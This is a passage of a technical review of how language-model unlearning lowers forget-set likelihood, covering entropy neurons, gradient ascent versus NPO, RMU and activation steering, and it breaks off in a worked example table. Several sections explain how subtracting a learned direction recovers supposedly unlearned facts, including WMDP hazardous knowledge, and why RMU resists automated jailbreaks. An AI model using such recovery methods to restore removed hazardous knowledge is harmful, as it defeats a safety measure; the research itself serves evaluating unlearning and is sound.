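Language models already contain neurons that use normalization to adjust the model's confidence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies "entropy neurons" in the last MLP layer, which have large output weights but almost no direct effect on the logits. GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and its output matrix maps about a dozen directions in that space to nearly zero. The entropy neurons write almost entirely into those directions. This increases the norm of the residual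 stream, so the final normalization scales all the logits down, with little change in which token ranks first.

To check this, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average activation and measured how much the model's loss changed. They then repeated the measurement while holding the normalization's scale at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results were about the same. For six entropy neurons, the results differed substantially, and in some cases only a small fraction of the effect remained with the scale fixed. They also found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. When a text repeats itself, these neurons lower the model's confidence that the repetition will continue, which limits the loss when it doesn't.

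In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced the normalization layers in GPT-2 models, one at a time, with division by a fixed number while fine-tuning for a few hundred steps. The loss rose only slightly on most test text, but the entropy neurons became inactive, which confirmed that they depend on normalization.

An unlearning update could make such neurons more active on forget-like text, which would lower the model's confidence across the whole forget set without changing the middle layers where facts are thought to be stored. Neither study looked at unlearning, so they show only that this mechanism exists. Unlearning one of Baroni and colleagues' normalization-free models would be a good test of whether unlearning uses it, because without normalization a large unrelated vector cannot shrink the rest of the residual stream.

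### Why gradient ascent has no stopping point

In gradient ascent, the gradient on a forget token's logit has size $1-p_y$, which approaches 1 as the token becomes unlikely, so the logit keeps changing after that. Zhang and colleagues showed that, for a linear classifier, each further step on an already forgotten example changes the output by a roughly constant amount.

"Negative Preference Optimization: From Catastrophic Collapse to Effective Unlearning" also proves that gradient ascent moves a model's outputs on the forget examples away from their starting values in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them only in proportion to the logarithm of that number. The proof is for two-class logistic regression with plain gradient descent, and it assumes that the forget examples are nearly orthogonal and that there are no more of them than input dimensions.

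The reason is NPO's fading weight. Let $D$ be the drop in a text's log-probability since unlearning began, and suppose each gradient ascent step lowers the log-probability by 1. NPO multiplies the step by $2/(1+e^{\beta D})$, so after $t$ steps, treating the steps as continuous,

$$D + \frac{e^{\beta D}-1}{\beta} = 2t$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the two methods compare as follows:

| Steps | Drop under gradient ascent | Drop under NPO |
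|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 7.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 53 |

NPO also never quite stops lowering the likelihood of the forget text, but it soon slows greatly, because its loss and gradient both approach zero as the text's probability falls relative to its probability under the original model. Gu and colleagues argue in an appendix that NPO inherits gradient ascent's unbounded growth once the text is much less likely than it was under the original model, but their own formula implies the opposite.

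In 2024, Zhang and colleagues compared gradient ascent with NPO on TOFU, using Llama-2-7B-chat. They measured forgetting with TOFU's statistical comparison to a retrained model, in which a p-value above 0.05 means that the test found no significant difference between the two models. When the model had to forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent scored best at the sixth gradient step and then deteriorated quickly. At 5% and 10% it never reached 0.05, with or without a retain term. The model's divergence from the original grew explosively under gradient ascent but levelled off under NPO. NPO with a retain term passed the test at 10%, and also at 50% and 90% after they tuned the retain term's weight. Increasing that weight from 0 to 2 improved both forgetting and general ability. They suspected that the retain term preserved the form of the answers while NPO changed the details.

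The theorem doesn't fully account for these results. Zhang and colleagues trained with AdamW, which divides each step by a running average of past gradient sizes and so partly cancels a fading weight. The NPO result also hasn't held up everywhere. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated fourteen unlearning methods on Llama 3.2 1B, including NPO and seven variants of it, and none passed the same test at 10%. The best p-value was about 0.001.

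*Stable Forgetting* (Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2025) extended the argument about divergence to the weights. If the prediction loss grows without limit, the gap between the highest competing logit and the forget token's logit must too. In an ordinary multilayer network, the logits are the output matrix times the last layer's activations, so either the matrix or the activations must grow without limit. If the activations do, the gradients on the output matrix also grow without limit.

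A transformer's final normalization adds a complication that their proof leaves out. It fixes the size of the vector that the output matrix receives, apart from some learned constants. The gap between the logits of $j$ and $y$ therefore cannot exceed

$$\lVert u_j-u_y\rVert\,\lVert\mathrm{norm}(h)\rVert$$

where $u_j$ and $u_y$ are the two tokens' rows of the output matrix. If unlearning changes neither the output matrix nor those constants, the forget loss has a ceiling, even though gradient ascent keeps pushing. The loss can then stop rising while the weights below the output continue to change.

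Most methods don't diverge in practice. Yin and colleagues compared each unlearned model's answer margin with that of a model retrained without the forget set, measuring it at the position in each answer where the model was least certain. Gradient ascent alone sent the margin toward minus infinity and destroyed the model's general ability within tens of steps. The fourteen other methods, run on three sizes of Llama 3, ended above the retrained model's margin in 41 of 42 cases, most of them within a narrow band. The exception was gradient difference on the 8B model, which had also lost much of its general ability.

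Yin and colleagues call this the margin cliff. Their explanation is that many forget losses, including NPO, stop lowering a token's likelihood once it is low, while the retain term continues to hold the model in place. The forget term in gradient difference never fades, so for that method they assume the retain term sets a floor. They measured the margins in finished models, so their results don't show whether the margins would have stayed the same with more training.

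Their remedy is a loss that keeps training on a token until its margin reaches the retrained model's. It overshot that target when added to each of the fourteen methods in a short extra round of training. On the 1B model, the average margin ended 30.8 below the retrained model's, so the correct token's probability relative to its most likely alternative was typically about $10^{13}$ times lower than in the retrained model. General ability fell from 0.27 to 0.11 on TOFU's scale.

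The new loss reduced recovery in a relearning test. After fine-tuning on 20 forget examples, the models' word overlap with the correct answers on the remaining forget questions averaged 0.18, compared with 0.41 for the original methods. But the answers of a model never trained on the authors also share many words with the correct ones. Garg and colleagues' tables give two figures for such a Phi-1.5 model, 0.33 and 0.43. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models, but a score of 0.18 may reflect damage to the model more than successful unlearning. By the same comparison, 0.41 is weak evidence that the facts came back.

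### Which weights grow, and what bounding them does

Garg and colleagues measured weight growth in Phi-1.5 while it unlearned 10% of TOFU with gradient difference. They used LoRA, which leaves the pretrained weights $W_0$ unchanged and learns a small adapter, the product of two thin matrices $A$ and $B^T$. Over 1,000 steps, the norm of the MLP adapters rose to 280 times its starting value, or 245 times in a variant that starts the adapters from directions important to the forget set. The attention adapters grew much less. Gradients in the MLP layers reached about 100,000, while those in the attention layers rose from 15 to 850.

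The 280-fold increase shows where the adapters grew most, but not how large they became relative to the pretrained weights, because adapters start out very small. Growth in the MLP layers also doesn't show that facts were removed, even if those layers store most facts, because weights can grow in a layer without changing what it has stored.

To limit the growth, Garg and colleagues passed each entry of the MLP adapter through a bounded function:

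$$W = W_0 + \phi(AB^T)$$

They tried $\phi(x)=\tanh(x)$ and $\phi(x)=\sin(\omega x)$ with $\omega = 100$, both of which keep every entry of the update between −1 and 1. With sine, the MLP gradients stayed between about 10 and 100, and the updates settled after roughly 300 steps.

On TOFU, ordinary LoRA scored about $10^{-15}$ on the comparison with a retrained model, and general ability dropped from 0.52 to 0.28. The sine version scored 0.94 with general ability unchanged at 0.52, and the tanh version scored 0.34 with general ability at 0.49. Replacing the bounded function with ReLU, which has no upper limit, reduced general ability to 0.02. Clipping the weights to a fixed range gave intermediate results.

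Some of these figures are inconsistent. The sine version's forgetting score averaged 0.72 over five runs, well below the main reported score of 0.94. For Llama 3.1 70B, the text gives forgetting scores of 0.85 to 0.92, but the table gives 0.42 to 0.48.

Bounding the weights may also be unnecessary. In the same comparison, an ordinary LoRA adapter trained to maximize the entropy of the model's predictions on the forget set scored 0.79, with general ability at 0.52. This loss can't diverge because entropy has a maximum. It did nearly as well with unbounded weights as an unbounded loss did with bounded weights, which suggests that the main problem is leaving both unbounded.

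The bound is loose, because an MLP weight matrix has millions of entries and changing each one by up to 1 would wreck the model. The stability therefore probably comes as much from how the sine changes the training path as from the bound. The benchmarks also test only the model's outputs, not what remains in its weights.

### Cosine similarity and dot products

Some unlearning methods target activations instead of output probabilities. Circuit Breakers reduces the cosine similarity between the model's residual stream on forget texts and the original model's, until the two are orthogonal. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, point out that a model can lower this similarity by adding a large random vector while leaving the original content in place.

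If the original vector $h_0$ has length 10 and training adds an orthogonal vector of length 30, the cosine similarity with $h_0$ falls from 1 to 0.316. The dot product with $h_0$ stays at 100, so the addition does not lower a loss based on the dot product.

Cosine similarity also tends to make activations longer by its geometry. Changing the length of $h$ has no effect on its cosine with $h_0$, so the gradient $g$ with respect to $h$ is always at right angles to $h$. If a step moves $h$ directly along that gradient, then

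$$\lVert h-\eta g\rVert^2 = \lVert h\rVert^2+\eta^2\lVert g\rVert^2$$

and the vector gets longer every time. A small step on the dot product subtracts part of $h_0$, which shortens the vector as long as the two still point in similar directions. Real training moves $h$ only through the weights, so this is a tendency and not a guarantee.

Sondej and Yang observed that methods based on cosine similarity did tend to increase activation norms. Their replacement applies the dot product to the MLP layers' outputs:

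$$L = \frac{\max(0,\; m\cdot m_0)}{\text{average of } \lVert m_0\rVert^2}$$

Here $m$ is an MLP layer's current output and $m_0$ is its output in the original model. The loss reaches zero once the two are at right angles, so it has a stopping point. Dividing by the average squared length keeps later layers, which have larger outputs, from dominating. In Llama 3.1 8B, the dot-product loss disrupted the model much less than cosine similarity for the same amount of unlearning. This comparison supports their explanation but doesn't test it in isolation, because the two losses differ in more than their effect on length.

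They also tried losses on the logits. The best one lowered the forget token's raw logit until it reached zero. It strongly prevented the model from recalling harmful answers, but the model could still recognize them in multiple-choice questions. Stopping at zero is also arbitrary, because subtracting the same number from every logit can bring the forget token's logit to zero without changing any probability.

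### Where direct measurements are scarce

Gu and colleagues, who found the sharply peaked first-token distributions after gradient ascent and NPO, also have the most direct evidence on logit size. For each WMDP biosecurity question, they recorded the ten largest logits for the first token of the answer. Models unlearned with gradient-ascent methods, including NPO, had large values concentrated on a few tokens. The top logits of the original model and of a model unlearned with RMU were smaller. Large logits alone are weak evidence, but the peaked distributions mean that the gaps between logits must have widened too.

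Scaling cannot be the whole explanation, because it would have kept the original top token in the lead, and the new top token was rare or irrelevant. Unlearning also badly damaged the models. The original Zephyr-7B answered 1,591 general knowledge questions correctly, while the models unlearned with gradient difference or NPO answered 53 of the same set correctly. A milder unlearning run might not produce the same logits.

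Measurements of activation length are much harder to find. Sondej and Yang report that activations grew but not by how much, and Garg and colleagues tracked adapter weights, gradients and logits but not activations. Other researchers compare only the directions of activations. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) gives the cosine similarity between each layer's activations before and after unlearning, for the same inputs in five languages. It stays very high through the first two-thirds of the layers and drops sharply in the last third. The paper takes this as evidence that unlearning mainly changes the output stage and leaves the deeper encoding of the knowledge largely intact.

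However, cosine similarity can't show whether activations grew, since a vector doubled in length still has a similarity of exactly 1 to the original. A drop in similarity is also ambiguous. If the original vector has length 10 and the similarity is 0.316, the new vector could have length 31.6 and still contain all of the original, or it could have length 10 and contain less than a third of it. Reporting the new vector's length alongside the similarity would distinguish these cases.

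Interpretability tools can also hide the effect. Researchers often hold the normalization's scale fixed when they estimate how much each component contributes to a logit. Baroni and colleagues checked this shortcut on the attention heads of GPT-2 Small and found that its average error was 49% of the average true effect. An analysis of an unlearned model that used this shortcut would miss drowning almost entirely, because drowning works by changing the scale that the shortcut holds fixed.

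## Lowering it by adding one direction to the residual stream

Adding a single vector to the residual stream on every text that resembles the forget set can lower the likelihood of the whole set. Recalling different facts may depend on different neurons, but those neurons all take input from the same stream, so one addition can disrupt them all.

### Why one vector can block many facts

Consider a neuron in an MLP layer that helps to recall one fact. It fires when the dot product of its input weights $k$ and the residual stream $h$ passes a threshold. Adding a vector $r$ to the stream changes that input to

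$$k\cdot(h+r) = k\cdot h + k\cdot r$$

The extra term $k\cdot r$ is the same for every prompt. Suppose 40 such neurons recall 40 facts about two authors. Each neuron responds to its own question, but all of them also respond to what the questions share, such as asking about a writer's life. A vector that points against the shared part makes $k\cdot r$ negative for all 40 neurons. If each neuron's input exceeds its threshold by 2 on its own question, a shift of −3 silences all of them without changing their weights.

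A vector $r$ added near the output affects the logits more directly. Apart from the effect of normalization, it adds the same $Wr$ to the logits on every question, so it can raise the logits of a refusal's opening words each time. If the vector is long, normalization also shrinks the rest of the stream so much that it has little effect.

The model must not add the vector to ordinary text, so it needs a gate as well as a direction. One small weight change can supply both. If a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $A$, then adding the product of two vectors to $A$ gives

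$$(A + r\,w^{\top})\,x = Ax + (w\cdot x)\,r$$

The layer now adds $r$ in proportion to $w\cdot x$. If $w$ detects a feature of forget-like text, the addition is large on that text and close to zero elsewhere. In a seven-billion-parameter model, $r$ and $w$ together have several thousand parameters.

### Measuring and removing a direction

To look for such a vector, researchers compare activations before and after unlearning on the same prompts $x_1,\dots,x_N$. The difference in means at layer $l$ is

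$$r^{(l)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{(l)}_{\mathrm{un}}(x_i)-h^{(l)}_{\mathrm{orig}}(x_i)\right)$$

Averaging cancels most of what is particular to each prompt and keeps the shift they have in common. Dividing $r$ by its length gives a unit direction $\hat r$. A researcher can then subtract a chosen amount $s$ of that direction while the model runs, or project the direction out altogether:

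$$h' = h - s\,\hat r \qquad\text{or}\qquad h' = h-(\hat r\cdot h)\,\hat r$$

Suppose the original state had a component of 2 along $\hat r$ and unlearning added 30. Subtracting 30 restores the original state. Projection sets the component to zero, so it also removes the original 2. However, projection doesn't require choosing a strength, while subtracting the wrong amount leaves part of the shift or overshoots.

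If the vector came from prompts about something else and the forgotten answers return after either operation, the weights must have kept those answers. For example, a vector computed from questions about other authors can't contain the profession of a forgotten author's father.

### One direction across five languages

The main test of this kind on gradient-based unlearning is *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, by Chaoyi Xiang and colleagues (ICML 2026). They translated TOFU's English questions and answers into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B on the fictitious authors, and then unlearned 1% of them (two authors, 40 questions). Their main forget loss was DPO, which trained the models to prefer replies such as "I'm not sure" to the true answers, with a retain penalty on other authors. They graded the answers with a model that judges whether one sentence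 implies another, which agreed with human graders 89% of the time.

Unlearning in English worked well by that measure, cutting Qwen's score on the English forget questions from 93 to about 3. The activations changed direction mainly in the last third of the layers, and Xiang and colleagues split the change for question $i$ into a common part and a remainder:

$$h_{\mathrm{un}}(x_i)-h_{\mathrm{orig}}(x_i) = g + \varepsilon_i$$

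For most languages, the common shift $g$ was about the same size at every layer, while the question-specific part $\varepsilon_i$ grew towards the output. Chinese was an exception, with a much larger common shift between roughly layers 8 and 18. The unlearned model's activations stayed about as far from those of the original Qwen, which was never trained on the authors, as the fine-tuned model's had been. They should have moved closer if the model had lost the facts.

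For the steering test, they needed a vector that carried nothing about the two forgotten authors. They drew a substitute forget set from the retained authors, unlearned it from a separate copy of the fine-tuned model, and averaged the change in activations on the substitute questions, in English only. They then subtracted the resulting unit vector $\hat g$ from the model that had unlearned the real forget set:

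$$h' = h-\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\hat g$$

They did this at the last token, in three neighbouring layers of Qwen and about twice as many in Gemma. The subtraction recovered about 50% of the lost performance in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. It also brought back answers in the other four languages, although the vector came from English questions.

As a control, Xiang and colleagues replaced each extracted vector with a random one of the same length. The random vectors gave small, less consistent gains, which they attribute to noise diluting the suppression. The gap is large, but the comparison somewhat favours the extracted vectors. They tuned the strength $\alpha$ and the number of layers on the forget set itself, because they wanted an upper bound on what an attacker could recover, and they didn't tune the random vectors separately. The 50% and 90% figures are therefore best cases compared with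 an untuned control.

The results for gradient ascent and NPO matter more here than those for DPO, which trains the model to refuse and so may only have given it a refusal direction. The table gives the best recovery scores, out of 100, for gradient ascent and NPO on Gemma, and for DPO on Qwen with a vector taken from Chinese questions instead of English ones.

| Language of the question | Gemma, gradient ascent | Gemma, NPO | Qwen, DPO, vector from Chinese |
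|---|---|---|---|
| English | 56 | 69 | 68 |
| Chinese | 81 | 63 | 50 |
| German | 42 | 58 | 42 |
| Russian | 62 | 66 | 38 |
| Turkish | 52 | 51 | 56 |

The direction therefore isn't specific to refusal training, but the evidence for gradient ascent and NPO is more limited. It covers only Gemma, with strength and layer tuned for each language, and the paper gives no random-vector scores for these runs. Its NPO also differs from the standard version because it uses the model from before the TOFU fine-tuning as the reference.

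The recovery shows that the facts were still in the weights and that this direction controls access to them, but it doesn't show that unlearning had added a vector as long as the one subtracted at that layer. The subtracted vector was $\alpha$ times as long as the activation, with $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 1.2. The shift that unlearning had made in the early and middle layers must have been much smaller. For instance, two activations with a cosine similarity of 0.98 are only 0.2 apart once both are scaled to length 1. Subtracting a vector of length 0.5 at such a layer more than undoes the change there, perhaps making up for changes in later layers. Xiang and colleagues also report that they could steer at every layer with a much smaller $\alpha$, which fits a small shift spread across all the layers.

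One of their transfer results is hard to explain without something shared between languages. A Qwen model that had learned about the authors in Turkish scored only 11 on the same questions in English, but unlearning the English versions cut its Turkish score from 99 to about 44. Asking in English for an answer in Turkish had raised the score by 33 points, so English questions could retrieve facts learned in Turkish. Xiang and colleagues locate the suppression in late, language-specific layers. If it acted only on the layers that produce English, the Turkish score should not have fallen. A vector that the model adds on questions about these authors in either language would explain the loss better. Its gate would have to respond unevenly across languages, though, since unlearning in Chinese cut the Turkish score by only 17 points.

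The half of Qwen's performance that stayed lost may reflect facts that unlearning removed, or facts that it suppressed through the question-specific changes $\varepsilon_i$, which no single vector can cancel. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. Xiang and colleagues also warn that they studied simple facts learned by fine-tuning, with a small forget set, and that their results may not extend to pretraining knowledge.

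### RMU: training for the shift directly

Gradient ascent may arrive at a shared direction, but representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) asks for one. Li, Pan and colleagues introduced the method together with the WMDP benchmark. Before training, it draws a random unit vector $u$ and keeps it fixed. It then trains the activations at one layer:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{forget}}\left\lVert h^{(l)}_{\theta}(x)-c\,u\right\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{retain}}\left\lVert h^{(l)}_{\theta}(x)-h^{(l)}_{\mathrm{orig}}(x)\right\rVert^2$$

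The forget term pushes the activations at every token of every forget text towards the same vector, $u$ scaled to length $c$, and the retain term keeps other activations close to their original values. The loss has no term for the answer or its probability.

The method works on multiple-choice tests. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) applied it at layer 7 of Zephyr-7B with $c=6.5$. Accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 63.7% to 28.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 56.8%.

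The 2024 research note *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* compared the same model's activations with those of a published RMU version at the last token of hazardous prompts. The activations matched until layer 8, the first layer to read the output that RMU trains, where they diverged sharply and their length jumped. The note describes this as flooding the residual stream with "junk", so that the model produces gibberish on hazardous topics and behaves normally elsewhere.

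The paper then estimated the direction added for each topic by difference in means, and removed it to measure how much of the drop in accuracy it accounted for. With the directions removed, the model wrote coherently again and regained about 71% of its lost accuracy on biology questions and about 45% on cybersecurity questions. For a drop like the one Dang, Pham and colleagues measured, a 71% recovery would bring biology accuracy back to about 54%.

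The note interprets the remaining gap as deeper unlearning, since the model still could not use some of its knowledge after the junk was removed. It suggests that RMU changes neurons that used to fire on hazardous text so that they write the junk vector instead, which would destroy their earlier contributions. Preliminary checks of this idea were inconclusive.

In the set-up that Dang, Pham and colleagues describe, RMU trains only the target layer and the two before it. Every later layer keeps its original weights, including the middle layers where interpretability researchers place most factual recall. If the published model was trained the same way, RMU can't have removed any fact stored in those later layers. The gap that remains after projection might come from contributions lost from the three trained layers, from shifts that vary between texts and so don't show up in an average, or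 from useful content that projection deleted along with the junk. Losing contributions from the trained layers would be a kind of removal, but it would remove whatever helped the model recognize the topic at least as much as it removed facts.

### How long the added vector must be

Whether RMU works depends on its length setting $c$. Dang, Pham and colleagues kept $c$ at 6.5 and applied RMU at each layer from 3 to 31. It was effective at layers 3 to 10 and mostly failed from layer 11 on. In the early layers, activations on forget texts started out shorter than $c$ and grew rapidly towards it during training. In the later layers, they were already longer than $c$, their length hardly changed, and the forget loss didn't converge.

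Their remedy, Adaptive RMU, replaces the fixed length with a multiple of the original activation's own length:

$$c(x) = \beta\,\lVert h^{(l)}_{\mathrm{orig}}(x)\rVert$$

With $\beta = 5$, the target is always five times as long as the activation it replaces. Scaling the target this way lowered biology accuracy by 13.1 points more than RMU on average in layers 3 to 10, and by 15.6 points more in later layers. At layer 7, biology accuracy was 23.7% and MMLU accuracy was 55.0%.

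Dang, Pham and colleagues also varied $c$ at a single layer. As $c$ grew, the activations on forget texts aligned with $u$ until their cosine similarity was close to 1, and accuracy on WMDP fell faster. Very large values also damaged general knowledge. They derive the link between $c$ and alignment by treating all the later layers as one linear map, which is a rough approximation, so the measurements are stronger evidence than the derivation. The pattern is consistent with RMU adding a vector that has to outweigh the existing content of the activations. If RMU worked by deleting facts, there would be little reason to expect the effect to depend on the random vector's length relative to the activations.

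The same study recorded the largest logit for each of 30 generated tokens on 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions. These values were lower and less spread out in the RMU model than in the original. The RMU model therefore favors its top tokens only weakly, whereas Gu and colleagues found that models strongly favor wrong tokens after gradient ascent and NPO.

The fixed target also explains why RMU resists automated jailbreaks, which search for prompt text that brings forbidden answers back. These searches follow the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the prompt. Dang, Pham and colleagues argue that if the activations at layer 7 stay close to $cu$ whatever the prompt contains, that gradient is close to zero and can't guide the search. A model can therefore withstand this attack even though its later layers still hold everything they held before.

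### Whether a vector is enough by itself

Subtracting a vector from an unlearned model shows whether the suppression depends on that vector. To test whether a vector is enough to cause forgetting by itself, researchers add it to a model that has not been unlearned. Studies from 2026 appear to disagree on whether it is enough.

Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, added a truthfulness vector to Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B during inference, without training the models. They obtained the vector by training a simple classifier to tell activations on true answers from activations on false ones. Adding more of it made the models more truthful on a standard test but didn't produce selective forgetting. At each strength, WMDP and MMLU accuracy either both stayed the same or both fell.

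The same vector did cause forgetting when they trained the model to add it. Their training method, representational addition, changes RMU's forget target to

$$h^{(l)}_{\mathrm{orig}}(x)+c\,\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the chosen unit vector. With the truthfulness vector, Zephyr's average accuracy on WMDP fell from 54.4% to 28.2%, while MMLU accuracy fell from 58.4% to 54.9%. A random vector did about as well.

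This loss is an especially clear example of a shortcut because its minimum keeps the original activation in full. A model that reaches that minimum has deleted nothing at that layer. In one run with a random vector, the cosine similarity between the new and original activations on WMDP was 0.11. If the model had met its target exactly and the random vector was orthogonal to the original activation, the added vector would have been about nine times as long as the original activation.

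Almost any direction worked, provided it stayed the same throughout training. When Dang, Nguyen and colleagues drew a new random vector at every training step, the updates pushed in different directions and cancelled out. WMDP accuracy stayed at 53.1% and the activations hardly moved, with a cosine similarity of 0.98.

Other researchers have achieved selective forgetting without changing a single weight. Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, published in May, use a separate small model to compare each incoming question with clusters of forget texts. If the question isn't similar enough to any cluster, the language model runs unchanged. Otherwise their method, GUARD-IT, builds a vector $\hat v$ from the average activations on the matching clusters, minus the part they share with retained texts, and gives it the typical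 length of an activation. It subtracts a fraction of $\hat v$ at one early layer and rescales the result to the original length:

$$h' = (h-\alpha\hat v)\,\frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\lVert h-\alpha\hat v\rVert}$$

On TOFU's 1% split, the method passed the statistical comparison with a retrained model, with p-values of 0.77 for a one-billion-parameter Llama and 0.92 for a three-billion-parameter one. It failed on the 5% split, where the p-value for the smaller model was 0.0014. General ability stayed within 0.01 of the original throughout.

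Drowning can't explain this result, because the activation keeps its length. A small change of direction at the right layer was enough. With $\alpha=0.2$, the setting for both of these models, the subtraction turns an activation of typical length by at most about 12 degrees, which leaves about 98% of its length along the original direction.

In October, *Nullify* (Zhai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the separate model with a gate built from the language model's own activations. The direction $r$ is the average activation after a memorized answer minus the average after "I don't know", and the method subtracts a multiple of $r$ at ten layers. To set the multiple for each prompt, they collect the last-token activations $h$ of many prompts that the model should still answer, and keep the 75% of directions in which these activations have the least energy. The multiple depends only on the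 part of a prompt's $h$ that lies in those directions, so the correction nearly vanishes on ordinary prompts.

Their formula for the correction is a matrix $M$ applied to $h$, fitted so that $Mh$ is close to $r$ on forget prompts. Since every forget prompt has the same target, the matrix simplifies to

$$M = r\,w^{\top}, \qquad Mh = (w\cdot h)\,r$$

A small weight update can produce this same gated vector. The projection shapes $w$, which sets the size of the correction, and the correction always points along $r$.

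On TOFU with Llama-2-7B-chat, Nullify's p-value was 0.96 on the 5% split and 0.58 on the 10% split, and its general ability matched a retrained model's at 0.62. Despite these p-values, its outputs differed from the retrained model's. When asked the forget questions directly, the steered model still leaked too much, giving answers that contained the correct phrase 25% of the time, compared with 8.5% for the retrained model and 97.5% before steering. When prompts began with a few worked examples, it suppressed too much, giving such answers 1.4% of the time, compared with 7.4% for the retrained model.

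The gate accounts for most of the difference between these studies. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues added their vector to every input, and both successful methods also fail when applied that way. When Turani and colleagues applied one vector without the gate, the one-billion-parameter model's general ability fell to zero. When Zhai and colleagues left out the projection, general ability fell to 0.36 at the lowest strength they tried and to 0.01 at a slightly higher one.

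The choice of vector matters less. Replacing Nullify's direction with a random one of the same length cut the p-value on the 5% split from 0.96 to 0.47, which still passes the test, and left general ability at 0.60. The kind of knowledge doesn't explain the difference either. GUARD-IT lowered Zephyr's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5% and its MMLU accuracy by less than one point. The ungated truthfulness vector had failed on the same model and one of the same tests.

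Training therefore taught Dang, Nguyen and colleagues' models when to add a vector as well as how to add it, and some of their results suggest that the models also added it to texts outside the forget set. They trained a Llama 3 model to add a refusal vector on WMDP texts, with Wikipedia text as the retain set. Afterwards the model refused 100% of a set of harmless instructions, up from 3.8%, although its MMLU accuracy barely changed. The simplest explanation is that the model added the vector to instructions in general, which look like neither hazardous papers nor encyclopedia articles. A random vector had almost no effect on refusals, but the model may still have added it to the same instructions.

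By design, GUARD-IT and Nullify leave every fact in the model. Turani and colleagues note that anyone with the weights can recover the original model, and Zhai and colleagues describe their method as suppressing access to answers while it is active. Their results show that a gated vector is enough to pass a standard forgetting benchmark with no loss of stored knowledge. They don't show that gradient ascent or NPO builds such a vector. The evidence for that is the partial recovery in the multilingual study.

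### Neurons that push against the answer

Suppression can also come from many small contributions that don't share a direction. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) calls the neurons responsible "spurious unlearning neurons". They gain a negative influence on the target answer during unlearning, while the neurons that support the answer keep their positive influence.

Suppose supporting neurons add 5 to the answer's logit and opposing neurons subtract 1, for a total of 4. Unlearning can lower the total to −1 by reducing the support to zero or by strengthening the opposition from −1 to −6. The forget loss is the same either way. In the second case, the supporting neurons still add 5, so any later training that weakens the opposition restores the answer.

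The paper's method, SSIUU, adds a penalty to an ordinary forget loss such as gradient ascent's. It estimates each neuron's influence by multiplying parameters by their gradients, then penalizes changes in the influence of neurons that already make the answer less likely. Neurons that make the answer more likely can still weaken. The penalty isn't meant to reduce the negative influence that existed before unlearning, because that influence may be necessary for ordinary language. According to *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026), the aim is to make unlearning more resistant to retraining.

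A shared direction can be the combined output of many opposing neurons. If they all write along one vector, subtracting that vector cancels their combined effect. If each writes along a different vector, the average shift is small and steering recovers little, even though every supporting neuron is intact. Opposing neurons that write along different vectors could be why steering did not fully restore Qwen's performance.

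## How to tell which route a model took

Low probability on the forget set is consistent with every shortcut and with removal of the knowledge. To tell these apart, researchers run the original and unlearned models on the same prompts and compare more than the answer's probability. The table lists the signs to look for. Entropy, $H=-\sum_v p_v\log p_v$, measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similar two models' layers are.

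| Route | Visible sign | Measurement | Usual score that misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising rival tokens | The old runner-up, or the first word of a paraphrase, now leads, and the correct token is close behind | Ranks and logits of the leading tokens at the answer position, before and after | Probability of the original answer |
| Rescaling the logits | The ranking stays the same while entropy rises or falls | Fit of the new logits to the old ones; entropy | Prediction loss on the forget set |
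| Lengthening the activations | The residual stream becomes much longer on forget-like text | Norm of the stream at each layer, and its dot product with the original | Cosine similarity between the two models' layers |
| Adding one direction | Activations on all forget prompts move the same way | Share of the change on one direction; recovery after subtracting it | Accuracy on forget questions; CKA on forget prompts alone |
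| Removal, for comparison | Outputs resemble those of a retrained model | Relearning on other forgotten facts | Any output score, since suppression can match it |

### Computing the signs

To check for rescaling, take the few dozen leading tokens and subtract the average logit from each model's scores. The factor that best maps the old scores $z$ onto the new scores $z'$ is

$$a = \frac{\sum_v z_v z'_v}{\sum_v z_v^2}$$

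The fit is exact if the model only rescaled, but it has a large error on one or two tokens if the model raised a rival token. Fitting over the whole vocabulary would let thousands of irrelevant tokens determine $a$.

To check for a shared direction, let $d_i$ be the change in a layer's activation on prompt $i$, and $\bar d$ the average change over $N$ prompts. The share of the change that all prompts have in common is

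$$s = \frac{N\lVert \bar d\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert d_i\rVert^2}$$

$s$ equals 1 if every prompt shifts identically and about $1/N$ if the shifts of the $N$ prompts are unrelated, or 0.025 for 40 TOFU questions. If a model adds the same vector with strength 1 on one prompt and 3 on another, $s$ is 0.8, while the share along the single best-fitting direction is 1.

Ordinary fine-tuning may also move activations together, so the share needs a comparison with retain prompts and with a model fine-tuned without a forget loss. Unrelated prompts are also worth including. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (Chen, Pal and colleagues, 2026) found that unlearning leaves detectable traces in outputs and activations, and that the traces appear in outputs even on prompts unrelated to the forget set. These traces show that a model has undergone unlearning but don't identify the route.

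### One question worked through

One of TOFU's fictitious authors, Takashi Nakamura, has a father who is a mechanic. Suppose four tokens compete to name the father's job, with invented logits:

| State of the model | mechanic | engineer | teacher | farmer | Probability of "mechanic" | Entropy |
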